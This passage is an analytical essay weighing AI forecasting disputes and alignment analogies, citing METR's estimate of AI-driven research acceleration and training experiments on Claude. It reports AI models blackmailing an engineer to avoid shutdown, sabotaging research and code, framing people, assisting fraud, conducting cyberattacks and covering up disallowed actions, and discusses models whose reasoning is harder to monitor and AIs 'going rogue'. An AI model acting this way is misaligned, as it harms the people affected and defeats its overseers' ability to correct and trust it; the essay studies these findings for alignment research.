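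The average includes some predictions that were too high and others that were too low. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the $18 billion they had predicted. The average also depends on how they combine the results. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 percent of the expected pace, while averaging individual predictions gives 75 percent or more.

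Second Thoughts criticized *AI 2027* more sharply, pointing out that by its authors' own estimate, the speedup AI gave programmers was only 17 percent of what they had predicted for that point, and that the 65 percent figure owed a lot to benchmark scores and data center construction. Programmer speed deserves more weight than most of the other measures because the scenario depends on AI accelerating research. One *AI 2027* author replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction, which is at least evidence that customers found the products useful.

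Even a perfect score would not have separated the views very well, because Narayanan and Kapoor had published no rival numbers for SWE-bench or revenue, and they allow capabilities to advance quickly. Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace would move the scenario's takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029, which is still decades faster than they expect. The grade measures how well one team forecasts its own milestones. To compare the two teams, both would have to forecast the same quantities.

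### Research speed at Anthropic

The most informative result so far comes from staff of the testing organization METR, who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing its researchers and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

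This casts doubt on a prediction both sides made in their joint essay, that automation would accelerate research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". They didn't define "dramatically", but Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy uses the term for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

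The result surprised even the people whose mechanism it supports. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

The figure is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3. The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its central value is 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment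 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Faster progress at Anthropic doesn't contradict the economic part of Narayanan and Kapoor's normal view, which allows research to accelerate without limit because the delays come afterward. It does count against their statement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and they had said that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happened. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone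 out of work.

The acceleration supports the first half of the *AI 2027* mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research, but it is not direct evidence for the second half, in which the resulting systems overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. Kokotajlo's team could be right about AI companies while Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals, at least for a few years.

### How far the evidence should move someone

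Many results that each slightly favor one view can together feel more persuasive than they are. Someone's updated odds between the two views should equal their starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each new observation.

Suppose someone gives the AI 2027 view and the normal view a 50% chance each, and then sees one of two sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Probability under AI 2027 | Probability under normal technology | Combined likelihood ratio | New odds for AI 2027 |
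|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent observations | 0.6 each | 0.5 each | (0.6 ÷ 0.5)^5 = 2.49 | About 2.5 to 1 (71%) |
| One observation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 | 8 to 1 (89%) |

The single observation is much stronger evidence than the other five combined, and it would take twelve of the weaker kind to outweigh it. Benchmark records, revenue figures and impressive demonstrations are mostly weak evidence, because people on both sides expected a steady supply of them. Someone who follows the news closely can see dozens of these in a year and become much too confident.

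The five observations also have to be independent. If one new training method raises five test scores, the scores are closer to one observation than to five, and the odds should move to about 1.2 to 1 instead of 2.5 to 1. Much of the record since 2025 has this problem. Better reasoning by the same few models probably explains part of the progress in mathematics, forecasting and on the Remote Labor Index, so counting these as three separate confirmations would overstate the evidence.

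An observation that surprises both sides can still favor one of them, because only the ratio of its probabilities under the two views matters. Suppose an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one at Anthropic had a 4 percent chance under the AI 2027 view, roughly the probability in the most aggressive AI 2027 model, and a 1 percent chance under the normal view. Knowing for certain that it had happened would then favor the AI 2027 view by 4 to 1.

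But people have only a report of the acceleration. If investigators would report a doubling 80 percent of the time when it was real and 10 percent when it wasn't, the probability of the report is 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1, or 12.8 percent, under the AI 2027 view. Under the normal view it is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.7 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.2. If false reports were rarer, at 2 percent, it would be about 1.8. These inputs are invented too, but they show why the redactions matter so much. When an event is improbable on every view, a small chance of measurement error can remove most of its value as evidence, so independent confirmation from a second company would be very useful.

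The *AI 2027* team has since made forecasts that conflict with the normal view in the near term. The team's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In November 2026, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues went much further. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI systems that do research so well that it would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using them. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

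Narayanan hasn't moved in the same direction. In October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he still argued that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for them to serve as a road map. Suppose someone with his view gives a 1 percent chance to AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio in favor of *AI 2027* will be between 35 and 65, which would nearly settle the dispute. If it doesn't, the ratio in favor of the normal view will be only between 1.5 and 2.8, because *AI 2027* also gave a substantial chance that it wouldn't arrive by then. The forecasts in *AI 2027* are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. If governments or companies did so in 2027, the absence of such AI would be even weaker evidence for the normal view.

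## How can a dispute between two analogies be settled?

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team can name events that would count against one side. Most people who compare AI to something else give no date or probability, so listeners have to judge the comparison another way. Matthew Barnett, who also forecast that AI could push wages below subsistence, thinks listeners should usually refuse to accept such comparisons as arguments.

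Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, lists ten analogies, including Hinton's to nuclear war, Carlsmith's to an engineered virus, and Stuart Russell's remark that building AI is a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Barnett accepts using an analogy to explain an idea, but he argues that listeners come away thinking the speaker has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave, when often no such model exists.

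One of Barnett's examples comes from Ajeya Cotra, who compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but "could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a good upbringing doesn't guarantee good behavior. But if the aim is to show how AI will probably behave, he sees no reason to prefer the chimpanzee, except that a golden retriever would suggest the opposite conclusion.

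Someone could give a reason why one analogy fits better. Dogs are mostly safe because people bred them for temperament over thousands of years, which nobody did with chimpanzees. The choice between the two animals then depends on whether training an AI system is more like breeding a dog or adopting a wild animal, which researchers can investigate. Cotra gave a similar reason in the same conversation, when the host suggested comparing AI to a tool such as Google Maps. She said that programmers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, but nobody writes out the behavior of a modern AI system. Barnett agrees, and asks people who worry about AI to be as strict with their own analogies.

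### Judging the point or the comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Barnett was criticizing the wrong thing. Byrnes argued that future AI will be like aliens, domestic animals and today's language models in some ways and unlike them in others, so he rejects the question of which one it resembles most overall. He opened a physics textbook at random and found electromagnetic fields compared to shaking strings, a good analogy even though the two are very different. He thinks people should ask what point the speaker is making and whether the analogy misleads anyone about that point.

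Barnett answered that people object selectively. On LessWrong, a forum where many users take AI risk seriously, he gets more criticism for comparing AI to domestic animals than he thinks he would for comparing it to aliens, even though nobody has ever met an alien. Byrnes thought people should stop objecting to either comparison in the abstract. He seems right about the logic, but his standard works only when the speaker has made a definite point, and Barnett complains that many speakers never do. "AI is like an alien" could mean that AI will be hard to predict, that it won't share human concepts or that it will want to exterminate us.

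Other readers suggested rules for handling analogies. One would treat them as weak evidence, ranked below models and reference classes. This reader thought a reference class differs from an analogy only in degree, because it is harder to counter with a plausible rival. People who play "reference class tennis", answering each reference class with another, are therefore only trading analogies. The ranking is sensible on average, but a formal model with unchecked assumptions can be a worse guide than a careful comparison.

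Another reader thought abandoning analogies would be a mistake, because most people need something concrete. This reader proposed that writers should always pair an analogy with a plausible rival and explain which is closer to AI, or where AI falls between them. Cotra would then have had to discuss the golden retriever. But the writer also picks the rival, so someone who worries about AI can easily choose a weak one, such as a toaster.

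In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak examines the best-known comparisons one at a time. Critics of language models have called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Barak grants that developers train the models to imitate text, but the comparison is a poor guide to what the models can do. He compares two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. The larger one was only slightly better at imitation, giving the correct next fragment of text a probability of roughly 17.7 percent, compared with 14 percent for the smaller one. But it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller one.

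Barak's objections to the pessimists' comparisons are less convincing. He accepts that people will eventually build some AI that resembles a creature with its own goals, but doubts that most powerful AI systems will be like that. A pessimist could agree, because one such system might be enough to cause a disaster. Barak responds to the King Midas comparison, which Russell also uses, by pointing out that machine learning engineers already have standard ways to stop a system from fitting its training objective too closely. Those methods work because engineers can check performance on held-out data. Nobody has an equivalent check on whether a very capable system is serving people's interests, especially when people can't evaluate what it does.

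Barak is more persuasive when he tests a comparison of his own. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistics is. If so, neural networks should benefit greatly from a curriculum that runs from easy material to hard, as schoolchildren do. He has yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do, so he keeps the metaphor but no longer assumes that everything true of human learners carries over. He recommends saying "this aspect of AI is like X" instead of "AI is like X".

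### Five steps, and how each can fail

One way to compare two analogies is to start from Bartha's requirement that the speaker state how the shared features led to the outcome, then add Barnett's demand for equal strictness and Barak's habit of checking.

1. State the conclusion, including whether something *can* happen or probably *will*. This step fails when a speaker argues for "probably" and, under criticism, defends only "can".
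2. Name the causal mechanism in the precedent. Experts may not know what it was, as the argument over whether humans owe their position to intelligence or culture shows. An advocate can also invent a plausible one.
3. List the disanalogies that bear on the conclusion. The list has no natural end, and the two sides may disagree about whether a difference makes the conclusion more likely or less.
4. Put the rival precedent through the same three steps. The better of two analogies may still be a poor guide, because both can be wrong about AI.
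5. Look for direct evidence of the mechanism in AI. Present systems may lack something that later ones will have, and a result that both sides expected won't separate them. Dated predictions often fail as tests for the second reason.

The fifth step matters most, but people need the other four to know what to look for.

### Is training like evolution?

Nate Soares's comparison between AI training and human evolution is a good test case because it includes a mechanism and has drawn careful criticism. Soares expects that at some point an AI system will become able to master fields such as physics and psychology, far beyond anything in its training. He thinks its good behavior will prove shallow at the same moment and won't carry over. His central analogy, which he and Yudkowsky later used in their book, is that natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes without making that their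 goal.

He concludes that AI's abilities will leap ahead and that its good behavior won't keep up. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the use of evolution to support either conclusion.

The argument for a leap is that evolution, a slow process, built the human brain, which learns much faster. Human abilities then grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Developers train a neural network by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, and each adjustment slightly improves the network's score. On this analogy, training will also create something inside the network that learns much faster than the training process itself.

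Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human leap had a special cause. Each generation of animals goes through many billions of learning steps, but almost all of what it learns is lost when it dies, and only slight genetic changes reach the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on what they had learned, so their knowledge began to accumulate. AI training doesn't discard its results every few years, so it has no similar problem to fix. Vinding makes much the same objection to the chimpanzee argument.

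Pope concludes that people shouldn't cite evolution when forecasting the speed of AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from a reference class, because it excludes any past case whose mechanism we understand but can't apply directly to AI. Pope is more convincing about the mechanism. If humans leaped ahead because they stopped losing what they learned, and AI systems already keep what they learn, then the human case gives no reason to expect AI to leap ahead in the same way. But he goes too far in ruling out the illustration, because evolution still shows that a slow process can produce a fast learner. AI could also leap ahead for another reason, such as AI systems speeding up AI research.

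The conclusion about behavior matters more for safety. Pessimists treat the ancestral environment as humanity's training and the modern world as its deployment. They argue that the drives that served human genes well on the savanna served them poorly once circumstances changed.

Pope says this gets the comparison wrong. Each person's brain learns from birth, in response to rewards such as the taste of sugar. Someone who grows up near an ice cream shop learns to like ice cream because eating it is rewarding. Nobody alive today trained on the ancestral savanna and then moved to a city. The difference between ancestral and modern humans is therefore like the difference between two AI systems with different training, rather than an example of one trained system behaving badly in a new situation.

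This disanalogy is real and bears directly on the conclusion, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. Genes made sugar rewarding because sweet foods helped people survive, and the reward stayed the same when sweet foods became plentiful and unhealthy. Developers also have to reward things they can measure, such as a grader's approval, instead of what they want. If Pope is right, the pessimists should worry less about how trained behavior carries over to new situations and more about whether developers reward the right things.

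### Breeding as the rival precedent

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, those humans would quite likely have both traits across the whole range of present human behavior. If the friendliest and smartest of them kept running the breeding program carefully, it might not break down until their descendants were far beyond current human abilities.

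A member of MIRI's staff answered with the example of a tiger's fur. Tigers are bright orange and hunt in green jungles, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection didn't act against the color. Developers may be like the prey. They can select for the behavior they see and leave the system free to vary in ways they don't notice, which might matter later. Breeders have had the same trouble even with animals they know well. They bred bulldogs and pugs for their looks, and the dogs developed breathing problems.

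AI developers, however, have much finer control than any breeder. As another participant in the exchange pointed out, they can specify the right response to billions of inputs, and nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. Neural networks also tend to settle on simple patterns that fit their training, so developers aren't drawing at random from every system that would pass their tests. This participant still thought the situation dangerous, because nobody knows which training data would lead to the intended behavior. The tiger analogy doesn't help with that, since it doesn't show whether the simplest pattern that fits the data is safe.

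The table sets out what each comparison would lead someone to expect.

| Comparison | Mechanism | Behavior in new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Selection by results favors any drive that happened to produce those results | Good behavior breaks down once circumstances change |
| Learning within one lifetime | Behavior reflects the examples and rewards that the learner has met | Failures trace back to gaps or mistakes in the training |
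| Breeding of domestic animals | Breeders choose for temperament, check the result and correct it | Good behavior carries over widely, and fails far beyond the breeders' experience |

These expectations overlap, and any of the three can explain a single failure in a new situation. Training a system on one kind of case and then testing it on a very different kind is more informative. A large improvement on the second kind would surprise someone who relies on the natural selection analogy more than it would surprise someone who relies on the breeding analogy.

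### Experiments with Claude

Anthropic has run almost exactly that test. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several developers sometimes took drastic action in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training to prevent this, mostly on older Claude models.

They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts that closely resembled the tests, in which an AI system has a chance to reach its goal unethically and doesn't take it. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values and ethics lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them, containing about 85 million tokens (fragments of text), lowered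 it to about 1 percent. But training that resembled the tests didn't reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits.

The researchers then tried transcripts in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives thoughtful advice. The AI has no tools to misuse and nothing of its own at stake. Just 3 million tokens of these transcripts matched the results of the 85 million, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the final stage, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the misbehavior rate rose to 19 percent.

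In a further experiment, they trained a model on documents about those values and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In similar experiments, the benefits lasted through a later stage of training by trial and error.

The results give some support to both analogies. Someone who relies on natural selection would expect the model to learn to pass the test and little else, as it did at first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models that had the newer training. The advice experiment is harder to explain on that view, because training in one setting changed behavior in a very different one. Christiano's comparison suggests this should be possible.

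Kutasov and colleagues' account of the original failures fits Pope's comparison best. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary conversations, so the model had seen little about how to behave when working on its own with tools. The researchers think it fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AIs behave, probably including from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These failures look more like the result of a gap in a learner's education than of a hidden drive that selection happened to favor.

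These results suggest that training carries over better when developers explain the reasons for the behavior they want. If so, this counts against both the natural selection and breeding analogies, because they leave out one of the most useful things developers can do. Natural selection involves no explanations, and a breeder can't explain to a puppy why biting is wrong.

### Mixed results elsewhere

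Another experiment supports both sides. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended values before the usual training in good behavior. Two models could then receive identical training in good behavior and end up with different values, depending on which documents had come first. This supports the MIRI reply about tigers, because the same training was compatible with different values. It also supports Christiano, because the researchers chose the documents and so had some control over the outcome.

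A similar method didn't work at OpenAI. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made no substantial difference whether the documents were about good or bad AI. This suggests that the benefits depend on details nobody fully understands, though it isn't a failed replication, because OpenAI's model and documents were different from Anthropic's. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other companies may get different results.

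The most encouraging result is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents looked for ways to train out ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on a test they hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, all ten problems already had public tests. A breeder and the person who brought up tigers would both expect success with traits that are easy to measure, so this result doesn't settle their dispute about traits that nobody thought to measure.

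New problems have kept appearing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more in leading models working as agents in experiments, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that outside such experiments, Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

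In the same update, from December 2026, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment, which came from the same company seven months earlier, because that experiment showed that some carefully made training generalizes, while Lindsey is describing what often happens.

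For existing models, natural selection is a misleading analogy if someone concludes from it that good behavior can't extend beyond the training examples, but it is a good reason not to trust a system just because it passed a test that resembled its training. Breeding is the better comparison where developers can see the trait they are selecting for. Both analogies are incomplete because developers can also teach with explanations.

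### When misbehavior could succeed

None of these experiments involved a system that could have taken control from people, which is the case that matters for existential catastrophe. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which going rogue is a real option for an AI system "dangerous inputs." Developers have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that the good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. They can't give a system a real opportunity to go rogue as a test, and a very capable system might recognize a staged one as fiction.

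How big a step that is depends on what "new situation" means. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. A photo of a similar fork from a familiar angle is hardly a new test, while a photo of a wooden fork with two tines, taken from below a glass table, is a much harder one. According to the essay, most tests of AI behavior are like the first photo, and training a system as a chatbot and then letting it run the world would be like the second. Going from advising a user to resisting blackmail is a bigger step than most, but still a small one by that standard.

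Christiano's comparison also has a limit, since he expected breeding to fail eventually. *Returning to ARC* similarly observes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI and removing incentives for takeover typically expect these methods to stop working once people can't recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the methods may all fail at about the same time.

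Developers may already be losing some of their ability to see what they are selecting for. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's team is working on another way to inspect models, which is to read their internal activity directly. The breeding comparison becomes more apt for advanced AI if that works, and the comparison to the tiger's fur becomes more apt if it doesn't.

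So it is consistent to be pleased with current models and afraid of later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after long reflection over those a typical human would reach the same way. Yet he remains very worried about future systems. Kutasov and colleagues are also cautious about later models. They haven't seen their methods weaken in more capable models, but they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and their audits can't rule out catastrophic behavior in untested situations.

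More good behavior from present models would change the two sides' views less than one might hope. Suppose a pessimist thinks AI will behave well until it can get away with behaving badly. Good behavior before then is almost as likely if the pessimist is right as if an optimist is, so it is weak evidence against the pessimist. To make this view testable, the pessimist should say which abilities would let an AI get away with bad behavior, and what signs of trouble should appear in slightly weaker systems. An optimist should likewise say how much a situation can differ from a system's training before its good behavior becomes doubtful.

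### Can direct evidence replace analogies?

Barnett wants people to stop depending on analogies and use detailed arguments about AI itself. The research on Claude supports him. Researchers found by experiment that advice about other people's dilemmas makes a model less likely to commit blackmail, which they could not have learned by reading about apes or dogs. Anyone who wants to know how those models behave can now use that result instead of an animal analogy.

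The dispute is hard to settle because it is about systems nobody has built. Barnett expects future AI systems to learn from human data, share many human concepts and fill roles that people designed for them. He also expects developers to inspect these systems and select the ones people trust. He calls this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. A critic replied that he had given no explicit model and no concrete predictions, so the extrapolation amounted to "reasoning by analogy with extra steps".

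The critic is right that Barnett is still making a comparison, with today's language models as the precedent. They are a much closer precedent than chimpanzees, because developers will probably build the next systems with many of the same methods. But Byrnes points out that "AI" also refers to programs that work very differently, such as game-playing systems. The idea that the first dangerous AI will resemble a language model is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is still a hypothesis.

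Another reader thought the closest comparisons call for the most caution. Few people believe that comparing AI to an alien shows them exactly what to expect, the reader argued, but they easily assume that a pattern in current AI will continue. Barnett disagreed about aliens because the word makes him think of a fairly specific Hollywood invader. Both dangers seem real and have the same remedy. Someone who argues from today's models should also have to name the mechanism, list the relevant differences (such as future systems' greater ability and less visible reasoning) and say what would count against the conclusion.

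Researchers who have direct evidence still use analogies to decide what to try next. Kutasov and colleagues wrote some of their stories to show an AI with good "mental health", one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. Models learn about character largely from human psychology, so the researchers expected a model trained on these stories to generalize as a healthy human mind might. The stories reduced misbehavior, but the researchers don't know whether the psychology was responsible or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well. They could find out by comparing these stories with a set that leaves out the psychology.
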